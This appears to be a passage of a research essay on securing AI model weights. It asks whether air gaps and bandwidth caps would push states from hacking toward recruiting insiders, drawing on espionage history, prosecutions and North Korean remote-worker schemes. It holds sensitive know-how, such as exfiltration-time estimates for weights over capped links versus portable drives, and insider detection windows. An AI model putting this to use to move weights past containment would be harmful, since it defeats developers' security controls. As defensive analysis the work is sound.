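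All 17 toolkits attacked Windows, whereas AI developers generally train their models on Linux machines. ESET found no evidence of similar tools for other systems, but that may partly reflect where security companies look. Operation Highland, which did target Linux, went undetected for almost a decade.

Reports also tend to appear years after the activity they describe. Researchers first described the USBStealer toolkit publicly in 2014, but SecurityWeek notes that one sample dates from 2005. ProjectSauron operated for five years before anyone exposed it. If states changed their methods because developers isolated model weights in 2028, the first good reports might not appear until the 2030s.

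This delay makes trends hard to interpret. Researchers disclosed four of the 17 toolkits in the first half of 2020, which SecurityWeek took as a sign of growing interest in isolated systems. The disclosures could equally mean that analysts had become better at finding such tools, or that one discovery had helped them recognise others.

Organisations rarely disclose failed attempts, so the public record doesn't show how often states try each route. If a state approached 20 employees who all refused, and its hackers succeeded on their second attempt, the record would show only the successful hack. Finding a toolkit also doesn't establish whether its operators used it against one network or 50.

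This record therefore omits employees who leaked data from classified networks, even though some of them took far more than any USB toolkit is known to have collected. Their cases appear in the history of espionage, where investigators start with a person instead of software.

### Disconnecting the weights or limiting the connections

The displacement argument holds only if isolation makes remote attacks much less likely to succeed, and segmentation may not do that. In the invented example of a state that values the weights at 1,000, a human operation returned 90 after costs, and a remote attack cost 20. The state would switch to recruiting only if isolation cut the remote attack's chance of success below 11%. If segmentation cut it from 30% to only 15%, a remote attack would still return 130 after costs, and the state would keep hacking.

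A developer with a segmented network might therefore see no rise in attempts to recruit its staff because the network is still open enough that attackers don't need an insider. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the warning about insiders was exaggerated. Operation Highland is only one case, but it shows that attackers can keep using such openings for years without the defender noticing.

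A true air gap forces attackers to get a physical object across it, and the breach reports suggest that they will use unwitting employees if they can. Using these employees is still route displacement, but controls on drives will do more to prevent it than better background checks. Recruiting insiders becomes more attractive once the developer has blocked the USB ports, inspected everything that comes in and stopped reusing drives between the isolated network and outside machines.

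Weights are also much larger than the documents that most of these toolkits were built to steal. An unwitting engineer could carry malware into an enclave on a small drive, but could hardly carry terabytes out without noticing. The attackers would have to send the weights slowly through the capped connection, interfere with an approved transfer, or find someone willing to take a large drive out of the building. An air gap around model weights is therefore more likely than the air gaps in these reports to make a state look for a knowing accomplice.

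## Espionage history: nuclear secrets, ciphers and classified networks

Historical records can reveal an employee who copied files and left no malware behind, because spies confess, defectors talk and agencies eventually release their files. Espionage history also includes a few cases in which one government closed a technical route that another had been using. These cases are the closest we have to a before-and-after comparison for model weights, provided we can tell whether the use of human spies grew after the route closed or was already going on.

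### The atomic bomb: spies where there was nothing to hack

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept its secrets on paper and in people's heads, where foreign states could not copy them remotely. Managers divided the work into compartments so that most staff knew only what their jobs required.

The project also had a large counter-intelligence force. According to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), its agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Some agents took cover jobs to watch suspects, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to the same article.

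Soviet intelligence still got inside Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. The laboratory lists three known wartime spies on its staff: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. Historians named a fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had started spying in Britain before he reached Los Alamos. Hall, a teenage physicist, volunteered to spy in 1944. Compartments did little to limit Fuchs because he worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a bomb's core until it explodes, which was among the things the Soviet Union most needed to know about.

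None of this was displacement, because Soviet services had already been operating in the United States since the 1930s, as a historian says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, and they had no hacking operation to move people from. The case does show that isolation and compartmentalization don't stop an insider who wants to help the other side.

It also gives a rough check on how common such people are. Los Alamos had a few thousand staff and four known spies, or roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of at least one thief among 50 people with access to a model's weights would be about 5%, far below the 64% that follows from Nevo's assumption of one in 50. The true wartime rate may have been higher, since some spies may never have been found, and a state that targeted those 50 people would further raise the chance of a thief among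 them.

Finding a spy didn't always lead to a conviction. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe the case of Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist. The FBI and Army Intelligence identified him as a Soviet source and watched the Soviet officer who ran him, but Hiskey was never convicted of spying.

Fuchs escaped notice until American codebreakers deciphered old Soviet messages in a project known as VENONA. In 1948 they translated a message from 1944 that quoted him on the bomb's progress, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1995), a history written for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The lead became urgent in September 1949, when an American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test, of a bomb that the stolen information had helped the Soviets build.

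### 1948: the Soviet Union closes its radio links

After the war, the United States and Britain were reading a good deal of Soviet military radio traffic, but they lost access to it in 1948. Johnson describes an order in which the chief of the Soviet general staff told many recipients to send encrypted traffic only by landline. The encrypted radio links went off the air one after another, and when they came back, the Soviet military had changed its cipher systems and procedures.

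American codebreakers called this Black Friday. Johnson dates the order to 25 August, while CrimeReads puts the changes in late October. Both could be right if the changeover took two months, though the name fits October better because 25 August 1948 was a Wednesday.

The move from radio to landlines is a fair parallel to isolating model weights. Anyone with a good receiver can pick up a radio signal from another country, but tapping a cable requires physical access to it.

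An insider probably prompted the change. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* concludes that William Weisband, a linguist for the American codebreakers and a Soviet agent, probably warned Moscow. Johnson thinks him a very likely contributor but allows for other causes, including what the Soviets learned from captured German codebreakers and a general tightening of Soviet communications security. So the Soviets were already using human agents against American codebreaking before either side closed off any access.

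American and British intelligence then had to find other ways to learn about Soviet forces. The table shows the main ones.

| Response | Dates | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading unencrypted Soviet telegrams | From 1945, much more after 1948 | Technical | A major source on Soviet industry until the early 1950s |
| Continued attack on the new ciphers | Throughout the 1950s | Technical | Slow, and some advisers thought it hopeless |
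| Parachuting agents into the Soviet Union | From 1949 | Human | Soviet security caught most of them |
| Tapping military cables in Berlin | Planned from 1951, tunnel in use 1955–56 | Technical, with agents' help | Months of recordings, though a Soviet agent had betrayed the plan |
| Intercepting signals from missile tests | From 1956 | Technical | Data on Soviet missiles |
| Spy-plane flights over Soviet territory | 1956–60 | Technical | Photographs from 24 missions |

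After losing the encrypted Soviet military traffic, the Americans put most of their effort into other technical methods. The clearest case is their shift to telegrams on the Soviet civil network, an example of target displacement. Davis (2017) explains in *Candle in the Dark* that many of these telegrams went by radio because landlines did not reach the whole country, and that some carried details of arms factories and the nuclear programme. The Americans had begun collecting them in 1945, but this work became important only in 1948, after the military traffic was lost.

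Human operations against the Soviet Union increased after 1948, but the ciphers were not the only reason. Washington feared a surprise attack and would have wanted agents in any case. These operations failed because Soviet security made human spying even harder than technical collection. Johnson writes that the CIA had no secret agents inside the country in Stalin's last years.

Berlin was different because Western services could reach people there. The CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel Operation* (1968) says the loss of certain sources around 1948 made American officers more interested in tapping Soviet cables. It doesn't name those sources, but the timing fits Black Friday.

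The Berlin tunnel operation began with agents in the East Berlin telephone and telegraph administration, whose information had enabled the CIA to identify the most important Soviet circuits by March 1952. In January 1953 the agents routed one of these circuits to a post office in West Berlin for 15 minutes. Similar connections over the next six months mostly lasted two or three minutes, and the longest lasted 29. After these connections showed that a tap could work, the CIA and the British dug a tunnel of about 1,500 feet to the cables and installed a permanent tap.

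This technical operation needed helpers. Operations of this kind become more attractive once a purely remote attack stops working. The agents in the telephone office knew which cable was which and could connect one line to another, but they did not have to understand or carry away any secrets. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a network technician or a contractor with the building plans.

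An insider had told Moscow about the tunnel while it was still being planned. George Blake, a British intelligence officer, was working for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, which let the digging go ahead to protect him.

### Strong ciphers and John Walker

The closest historical parallel to the warning about weights is the Soviet purchase of US Navy cipher keys. By the 1960s the Navy was using cipher machines that the NSA considered safe from codebreakers. From then until 1984 the Soviet Union read a large share of the Navy's encrypted messages, because a communications specialist named John Walker sold it the keys.

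A cipher machine scrambles a message according to secret settings, which the sender and receiver must share. The Navy changed these settings regularly and printed them in advance on key lists. To read a message, the KGB needed to intercept the radio signal, know how the machine worked and have the right key list. Intercepting the signal was easy because ships broadcast over thousands of miles, but the KGB needed a theft or a traitor to learn how the machine worked and get the key list.

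| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | The Navy introduces the KW-7 cipher machine; an army warrant officer, Joseph Helmich, begins selling details of code machines to the Soviets |
| 1967 or January 1968 | Walker offers the KGB a key list for another machine, the KL-47 |
| January 1968 | North Korea captures the American spy ship *Pueblo*, with a KW-7 aboard |
| Late 1960s | The KGB sets up a department to recruit foreign code clerks |
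| 1976 | Walker retires from the Navy; his friend Jerry Whitworth continues to supply material |
| 1984 | Whitworth retires; Walker's former wife reports Walker to the FBI |
| 1985 | The FBI arrests Walker and three accomplices |

*Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) says Walker began selling material in 1967 or earlier, whereas the U.S. Naval Institute gives January 1968. Smith, a Navy captain, thought the ciphers were probably sound and called recruiting an agent "the easiest way to exploit secure communications". A KGB officer who defected in 1985 said that Walker's material let the Soviets decipher over a million messages.

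It is tempting to conclude that good ciphers pushed the KGB towards people. There are several reasons to be careful.

Walker approached the KGB himself, bringing the next month's settings for the KL-47 and saying he wanted to earn money (USNI News, 2014). To decide whether to trust him, the KGB checked his key list against NSA papers that an earlier spy had supplied. Soviet intelligence was already buying such material. In the 1930s, long before the KW-7 was built, it had an agent in the British Foreign Office's cipher department.

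The new KGB department looks like better evidence of a change in effort. A later volume of the NSA's history, released by the US declassification appeals panel ISCAP, describes it as the Sixteenth Department, created to recruit and run foreign code clerks. The NSA heard that 20 of the department's staff worked full time on North Americans. The KGB could have created it because there were ciphers it could no longer break, or equally because Walker's success had encouraged it to look for more like him. The history dates the department only to the late 1960s, which is too vague to show whether it came before or after Walker.

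The technical route was not fully closed either. The NSA found that the KW-7 and a related machine might be open to codebreaking if the Navy sent too many messages through them, according to the history released by ISCAP, and the Navy routinely sent six times the safe volume. Soviet codebreakers may therefore have been working on the same traffic mathematically while Walker was selling the keys. In that case the Soviet Union was pursuing both routes at once, as the theory predicts for a state that has the resources for both.

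Strong ciphers did change what a sailor had to sell. If the KGB could have read the Navy's messages without help, a key list would have been worth little to it, just as a second copy of stolen weights is worth little. Because the ciphers worked, the keys were worth almost as much as the messages they protected, and every clerk who handled them could sell them. This is a weaker effect than the KGB deciding to recruit more people. It requires no decision by the state, only a buyer who recognises the value of what a volunteer offers.

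Isolation would likewise raise the value of an enclave administrator's login, which might become the only way in.

The damage supports the strongest version of the warning, at least for the systems whose keys Walker sold. Once an insider was selling the keys, a good cipher protected the Navy little better than a bad one. Smith thinks many of the messages were months old by the time the Soviets read them, which would have limited some of the damage. But the messages also showed the Soviet Navy how American weapons and sensors were developing.

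Walker himself recruited his brother, his son and Whitworth, so the KGB gained new sources without its officers having to approach them. A count of approaches by foreign officers would have missed all three.

The way the Navy ran its system was partly to blame. Smith argues that the NSA's rules for handling keys would have given adequate protection if people had followed them. In a 2005 master's thesis, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, Laura Heath examined why one of these systems was so defenceless against a single sailor. The Walker case is therefore better evidence about strong encryption combined with weak control of people than about the effect of improving both.

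From the early 1970s, a senior naval intelligence analyst noticed that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have, but he had no proof, and the Navy blamed careless talk and predictable routines. Replacing the ciphers across the fleet would have been enormously expensive, which made the other explanations easier to believe. A developer that has just spent heavily on an air gap could make the same mistake and look for a leak everywhere except inside the enclave.

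Comparing 1948 with the Walker case suggests that when a government makes its communications much harder to read, an attacker's response depends on how easily it can reach people with access. The Americans turned mostly to other technical methods because they could hardly reach anyone in Stalin's Soviet Union. The KGB had an easier job because it was working in an open country, where a sailor with debts could find the Soviet embassy in the phone book. Most leading AI developers work in open countries, have staff who travel and publish, and hire from all over the world, so the Walker case is more relevant to them.

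### Bugged typewriters in Moscow

Soviet intelligence also got around American ciphers by reading documents before anyone encrypted them. According to Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), an NSA history, the Soviets hid bugs in 16 IBM electric typewriters used at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad between about 1976 and 1984. Each bug sat inside a metal bar that looked solid. It sensed the movements that brought each letter into place and radioed the results to a nearby listening post in short bursts.

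The bugs were most likely installed while Soviet customs had the typewriters. The NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install one, and Maneki reports no sign that any American had helped. The attack relied on physical custody of the machines, so vetting the embassy's staff would not have prevented it.

The typewriter bug was also hard to find. In 1978 a technician examined the embassy's typewriters and X-rayed the motor and power switch, where he expected any change to be, but the bugs of that time ran on batteries and didn't alter those parts. In 1984, after another country had found a bug in its own embassy's equipment, the NSA flew in replacement machines and took about 11 tons of equipment home to X-ray, in an operation called Project GUNMAN. Its specialists found the bug in a typewriter, though they had expected it to be in a cipher machine.

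The typewriter case is weak evidence that better ciphers pushed Soviet intelligence towards bugging. It had been bugging American diplomats in Moscow since at least 1945, when schoolchildren gave the ambassador a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside. Better ciphers may have made typewriters a more attractive target, but the practice was already well established, and the host country controlled the customs shed, the electricity and the lifts.

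Some components of an AI developer's servers come from factories in a rival's territory, even if the servers themselves don't normally pass through the rival's customs service. A crate could easily be out of sight for half an hour. The NSA protected the replacement equipment with tamper-evident bags, seals with microscopic markings and light sensors that recorded when anyone opened a trailer. A developer could take similar precautions.

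### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Governments have kept their most sensitive computer networks separate from the internet for decades, and the largest known losses from them came through people with valid logins. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, many of them copied onto CDs. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret intelligence in online chat groups.

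No state is known to have recruited Manning, Snowden or Teixeira for their disclosures. Manning and Snowden said they wanted the public to know what the government was doing, while Teixeira seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends. Their cases show how much damage an insider can do on an isolated network, but they don't show that isolation led anyone to recruit insiders.

The Manning and Teixeira cases show insiders getting round partial controls by using methods that the existing rules left open. After an infected USB drive carried foreign malware onto American military networks in 2008, the Pentagon restricted such drives. Manning copied files onto CDs. The Pentagon then limited the copying of files to discs, and Teixeira typed out what he had read and later photographed printed pages. Manning and Teixeira had different motives, and the cases don't show a single attacker changing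 method.

States have also recruited people with access to such networks. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied there until her arrest in 2001. She rarely took documents out of the building. Instead, she memorised them and typed up what she remembered at home. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had volunteered to spy for the Soviets, searched the bureau's computer system for signs that investigators suspected him.

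Neither case allows a comparison of the demand for well-placed insiders before and after the networks were separated. Cuba recruited Montes before she had any access to the agency's secrets, and Hanssen began spying in 1979, when the FBI still kept most of its files on paper. Both careers are consistent with a steady demand and give no sign that separating the networks increased it.

When states wanted military secrets but could not easily reach classified networks, they often hacked the companies that built the weapons. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare from a US Navy contractor. The material was highly sensitive, but the contractor kept it on an unclassified network.

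This looks like target displacement, though the hackers may have been attacking contractors all along, and nobody outside their service knows what else they had tried. Still, the theft did not need a recruited employee, and it shows that a state can get much of what it wants by finding a badly protected copy. For AI developers, the equivalent of these contractors would be cloud providers, outside testers and business partners that hold a copy of the weights or run the model on their own machines. If one of them keeps its copy on a connected system, a state has less reason to target the enclave's staff.

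### How model weights differ from older secrets

Most of these spies passed on secrets that a person could remember, photograph or carry in a pocket. Ronald Pelton, the extreme case, took no documents to his meetings and relied on a nearly photographic memory. He had already resigned from the NSA when he contacted the Soviet embassy in 1980, and KGB officers questioned him for about 44 hours on his first trip to Vienna. Among other things, he gave away an American tap on a Soviet undersea cable, for which the KGB paid him $35,000 over five years, according to the history released by ISCAP.

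A former employee can't sell weights this way, and Teixeira's method wouldn't work either, because a 2-terabyte file would fill about 670 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. Someone has to copy the file by machine, and the table shows how long that takes either over a capped network link or onto a portable drive that writes 100 megabytes a second.

| Material | Size | Over a link capped at 100 kilobits a second | Onto a portable drive |
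|---|---|---|---|
| The diplomatic cables Manning leaked | About 1.6 gigabytes | 36 hours | 16 seconds |
| The submarine data stolen in 2018 | 614 gigabytes | About 19 months | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | About 5 years | 5 hours 30 minutes |

A cap that would barely have delayed Manning would greatly slow the theft of weights, but it does not stop someone from copying them onto a device. Memory cards the size of a fingernail now hold 2 terabytes, so the size of the file protects it only if nobody can plug in a card and leave it there for an afternoon. The historical record therefore probably overstates the danger from staff who can only see the system, but it is a fair guide to the danger from those who can connect something to it.

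The employers also differ. The Manhattan Project could put an agent behind a hotel desk for two years. A private company can't do that, and it has no government clearance system behind its hiring. It is hard to say how much this matters. Walker, Pelton, Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all held security clearances, so clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty, but we can't tell from these cases how many other people it kept out or deterred.

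Older secrets also stayed valuable for longer than a frontier model, which may be out of date within months. American codebreakers were still working on VENONA messages in 1980, 35 years after the Soviets had sent them. In Berlin, about seven years passed between the loss of the radio traffic and a permanent tap, far too long for a state that wants one particular model. This is another reason for a state to prefer an agent who stays in place.

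A thief who wants only one model would be harder to catch than Walker was. Each key list covered only a short period, so Walker had to keep making deliveries, and each one gave the FBI a chance to catch him. It finally did when he drove out to leave a package by a telephone pole in Maryland. Someone who steals a model's weights needs to succeed only once and can then resign. Monitoring that would eventually have exposed Walker may detect this theft too late, because the developer has to stop the first copy from leaving the building.

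## Court and expulsion records: what human operations cost the attacker

Anyone who steals weights in person risks arrest by the local police, as does an intelligence officer who travels to recruit the thief. A remote hacker avoids this risk. If the operation fails, the state may lose the officer, the thief and their equipment, and investigators may uncover earlier operations that used the same people or tools.

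Court files and official statements give dates and sums for some of these losses. Only failures reach court, so the cases show what an attacker loses when an operation fails, but not how often operations fail.

| Operation | Who risked arrest | Length of the attempt | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers working from home, 2014–18 | Nobody who stayed in Russia | Over three years | None known | Three charged, no known arrest |
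| Russian team in The Hague, 2018 | Four officers with diplomatic passports | Days | None known | Expelled within hours |
| Approach to a GE Aviation employee, 2017–18 | One Chinese officer | 13 months | Travel costs and a stipend | Arrest in Belgium, 20-year sentence |
| Approach to a Tesla employee, 2020 | One recruiter for a criminal group | Five weeks | $1 million promised | Arrest and guilty plea |

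### Officers who travelled when hacking failed

In October 2018 American prosecutors charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over attacks on anti-doping bodies and other organisations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes how they divided the work. Three hacked from Russia. If they couldn't capture a password, or the compromised account didn't have access to the right files, a second team flew to the target's location and broke in through Wi-Fi, including hotel networks, then passed the access to colleagues in Russia.

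This is unusually direct evidence of a state changing its route of attack, because the GRU kept the same targets and sent people when hacking fell short. But the obstacle was a missing password, not an air gap. The account also comes from prosecutors, and no court has tested it.

Close-access operations of this kind can be quick. Two of the officers arrived in Lausanne on 18 September 2016, and within about a day they had broken into the Wi-Fi of a conference hotel and stolen a Canadian anti-doping official's password. They only had to be near someone who used the hotel's network, and didn't have to cultivate an agent.

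In April 2018 four officers travelled to The Hague to break into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They parked a rented car beside the building with their equipment in the boot. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April, and the authorities escorted them out of the country within hours, according to the American radio station WYSU (2018).

The four had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was analysing chemical agents, so they lost that operation too. Data on the equipment they abandoned also exposed earlier operations, showing connections to the Canadian official's hotel in Switzerland and to a hotel in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. The Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW* reports that the team also left behind a taxi receipt for a ride from GRU headquarters to a Moscow airport. Moscow dismissed the allegations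 as "big fantasies" (DutchNews.nl, 2018).

The officers themselves faced a fairly mild penalty. The Dutch sent them home instead of prosecuting them, and in 2023 Wired reported that one of them, Evgenii Serebriakov, had become head of a GRU hacking unit. He could still direct hackers from Russia, though traveling in the West was no longer safe for him.

The hackers who had stayed at home lost even less. All three were also defendants in a separate American case over the 2016 presidential election. Marañon (2020), in *Justice Department Charges Six Russian GRU Officers for Widespread Hacking Efforts*, reports charges against six more officers, all living in Russia. No arrest of any of these nine appears to have become public. Unlike a close-access team, a hacker can avoid the risk of arrest abroad by staying at home. Hackers who travel do take that risk. In July 2025, Italian police arrested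 a Chinese man in Milan whom the United States accuses of hacking for the Chinese state.

States have a reason to look for remote substitutes for sending people, and the GRU seems to have found one. According to the security company Volexity, GRU hackers got into an organisation in Washington in 2022 without sending anyone there. They hacked another organisation nearby and used one of its computers to join the target's Wi-Fi. Nobody outside the GRU knows whether the failure in The Hague prompted this. The method would not work against a weight enclave that bans wireless devices, so the GRU would have to send someone or find another way in.

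### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Recruiting an employee usually takes longer than breaking into a hotel network. Xu Yanjun, a career officer in China's Ministry of State Security, was targeting aviation companies by December 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. He recruited their employees to travel to China, often by inviting them to give a university talk, and paid their expenses and a stipend. While a guest was at dinner, Xu's colleagues would hack or copy their computer in the hotel room.

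In March 2017 an employee of GE Aviation in Cincinnati received one of these invitations. Xu wanted the design of the company's composite fan module for jet engines, which no other company had been able to duplicate. The employee went to China in May and met him. After the trip the FBI took over the correspondence, posing as the employee. In January 2018, with the FBI's involvement, the employee emailed Xu a two-page company document. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the employee's work computer and proposed a meeting in Europe. He arrived in Belgium on 1 April with cash, and the authorities arrested him.

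Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. Press reports in November 2024 said the United States had returned him to China in a prisoner exchange, so he seems to have served less than half of his sentence. A state can sometimes get an officer back, but in this case it took more than six years.

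The ministry lost an agent and the secrecy of another operation, as well as one officer's time. Evidence at the trial showed that in 2013 Xu had directed an insider at a French engine maker's plant in China to put malware on a visiting colleague's computer, in order to reach the company's network in France. American prosecutors also won the conviction of Ji Chaoqun, an agent Xu had run in Chicago. Xu had given Ji the names of at least nine people to consider for recruitment, and Ji had joined the US Army in the hope of getting a top-secret clearance.

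Xu could host his guests and direct the French operation without leaving China, where foreign police couldn't reach him. They caught him when he travelled to Europe. So an AI developer's risk depends partly on where its staff travel and its suppliers operate. An engineer who visits a rival state, or a supplier with a plant there, gives that state's intelligence officers a chance to recruit without going abroad. This is why the SL5 draft's rules on reporting foreign contacts and travel are useful.

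### What an attacker offered a Tesla employee

The most detailed record of a bribe comes from a criminal extortion plot in which prosecutors alleged no state involvement. In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, contacted an acquaintance at an American company. The FBI's complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), calls the company only "Victim Company A", but Elon Musk, its chief executive, soon confirmed that it was Tesla.

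Kriuchkov entered the country on a tourist visa and took the employee and two companions on trips at his own expense. On 3 August, in a bar near Reno, he offered the employee $500,000 to put malware on the company's network. His group planned to steal data and threaten to publish it. The employee reported the offer, and by 7 August the FBI was recording their meetings. The employee asked for $1 million, and the group agreed.

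According to Kriuchkov, the group would also spend $250,000 on the malware and another $250,000 on his own fee, which it had halved to help pay the employee. This would bring the total to $1.5 million, against an expected ransom of about $4 million. Most of the money was due only if the attack succeeded. The group offered an advance of roughly $10,000, then delayed paying it. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021.

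At this price, a RAND tier-4 operation, with a budget of up to $10 million, could pay for six attempts, and a tier-5 operation could pay for more than 600. An employee might want more money to carry weights out of a building than to open an infected file, since the theft would be harder to pass off as a mistake. Even so, lack of money is unlikely to stop a leading state.

Kriuchkov failed because the employee told the company, which promptly contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The employee asked for no payment, and the FBI attributed the decision to patriotism and a sense of obligation to the employer. Because a report like this alerts the company, a state with enough money for 600 approaches can't count on 600 independent attempts.

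### Mass expulsions and the people who replaced the officers

Governments can also remove many intelligence officers at once without having to prove a crime. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European countries expelled more than 600 Russian officials within the year. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, judged that over 400 of them were spies (*Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, 2022). McCallum called the expulsions the most significant strategic blow to Russian intelligence in recent European history.

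Expulsion works better if the host country also stops replacements from arriving. Britain expelled 23 Russian spies in 2018 after a former GRU officer was poisoned in Salisbury. By November 2022, it had refused more than 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications on national security grounds.

By October 2024, European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats, according to the Khaleej Times' *MI5 spy chief details security threats facing UK* (2024). Two years later, McCallum put the number since the invasion at 1,000, which may include expulsions by countries outside Europe. Hungary expelled ten more in September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Hungary Expels 10 Russian Diplomats for ‘Unacceptable Activities’* (2026).

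McCallum said that the loss of its embassy staff had forced Russia to rely on native volunteers and criminal proxies, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Russia switched from one human route to another and continued its operations, though probably with less skill, since hired criminals lack a career officer's training.

MI5's workload doesn't show whether the expulsions reduced spying. Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, reported that the number of people MI5 investigated for possibly working for a hostile state rose by 35% in a year, but that figure covers every hostile state, not just Russia. MI5 was also looking harder, which leads it to find more suspects. By October 2026 it was devoting more resources to state threats than during the Cold War, according to Meduza's *Britain’s domestic intelligence agency is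 devoting more resources to foreign threats* (2026).

Using proxies moves the risk of arrest away from a state's own officers. Proxies also know less, so they can reveal less if caught. Iran uses criminal proxies in Britain too, and Al-Monitor reports that operations connected to Iran have led to more than 50 arrests there. But using proxies doesn't necessarily protect the state from blame. MI5 publicly holds Russia and Iran responsible for what their proxies do, although both governments deny responsibility.

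A hired criminal can watch a building or set fire to it, but can't enter the enclave where the weights are kept, so the state would still need an employee or contractor with access. A proxy could recruit that person, as Kriuchkov tried to do for his group, while appearing to be an old friend on holiday.

A criminal go-between who handles stolen model weights can also keep a copy and sell it to another country. A state that wants an exclusive advantage may therefore prefer to use its own officers for the last stage of the theft, despite the greater risk.

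### Remote workers and online recruiters

North Korea can cheaply place people inside foreign companies without sending them there. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities, then do the work from abroad. Accomplices keep the company laptops in the country where the workers claim to live and connect the workers to them, an arrangement known as a laptop farm. Some of the workers are among their employers' top performers, according to Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026). Nisos sells investigations of employment fraud, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it says a suspected North Korean worker also applied for a job there.

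The accomplices take most of the risk of arrest. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. She had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. Because one accomplice supported so many placements, each cost North Korea far less than a trained officer would have.

The workers also go undetected for as long as skilled hackers do. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security company's 2025 investigations, gives a median time undetected of 122 days for both North Korean IT workers and cyber espionage. The median for all intrusions was 14 days.

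The North Korean scheme depends on remote work, which a fully isolated developer can't offer, so it may not undermine the argument that human operations against such a developer are expensive and risky. The SL5 draft requires even terminals on the wider research network to be in guarded rooms. A worker abroad can't use those terminals, and an accomplice hosting laptops in the country can't provide access to them. Isolation therefore blocks the cheapest form of human-enabled access along with remote hacking, which is a diffusion of benefits. The scheme would still work against a developer that isolated its enclaves but let remote staff use the research network, and it could still give access to know-how kept on ordinary office systems.

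Intelligence officers can also recruit without leaving their own country. MI5 said in 2021 that people using fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people on LinkedIn over five years. Each approach takes little more time than writing a message, and an officer can ignore the people who don't reply.

When two Chinese operations that used online recruitment failed, American courts imprisoned the agents, but the intelligence officers behind them stayed beyond the reach of the American authorities. In 2017 a supposed headhunter on LinkedIn contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer. Mallory flew to Shanghai to meet Chinese intelligence officers, who paid him $25,000, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs. The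 American authorities arrested him when he flew to the United States in 2019, and he received a 14-month sentence.

Isolation does less to prevent this kind of recruitment because the employee already works on site, although they would still have to get the weights out. The officer can stay safely at home throughout, but the employee takes a large personal risk and may refuse or ask for much more money.

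### How long insiders go unnoticed

Mandiant's figure of 122 days is one of the few measurements of how long a state's insiders last, but it covers only remote workers who were eventually found, at companies that then brought in Mandiant. Most of these workers want a salary, so they have a reason to keep the job as long as they can. A thief who wants a model's weights might leave much sooner.

The other evidence is anecdotal. Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee that his group's oldest project was three and a half years old and that its insider still worked for the victim. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to reassure a nervous recruit. He also admitted that another project had collapsed because the insider failed. Some government spies have lasted far longer. Ana Montes worked for Cuba inside the Defense Intelligence Agency for 16 years, and John Walker sold Navy secrets for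 about 17 years.

All these figures leave out insiders who were never caught. If investigators find 10 of 20 insiders after a median of 122 days and never notice the other 10, the published median will still be 122 days. The share of insiders who are caught is hard to measure because only the service that recruited them knows how many it has.

The data cap has to be low because an insider could otherwise copy a model well before the 122 days had passed. An insider who compressed the 2-terabyte file from the earlier example could send it out through a 1-megabit-per-second link in under three weeks. At 100 kilobits per second it would take about six months, so investigators would catch at least half of such insiders before they finished. The cap would not slow an employee who can plug in a drive and copy the file onto it.

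Detection can also come too late to establish what happened. Mandiant found that intrusions using a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. By the time those organisations detect the intrusion, they have lost the record of how the attackers got in. A developer that keeps logs for 90 days would have the same problem with an insider detected after 122 days.

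### Would these costs deter a state that badly wants the weights?

The losses in these cases count towards the expected damage from exposure in the earlier break-even calculation. The GRU lost four officers' ability to travel, some equipment and the secrecy of a few old operations. China lost an experienced officer for more than six years. A leading state that expected the weights to save it hundreds of millions of dollars, or to give it a military advantage, could reasonably accept either loss.

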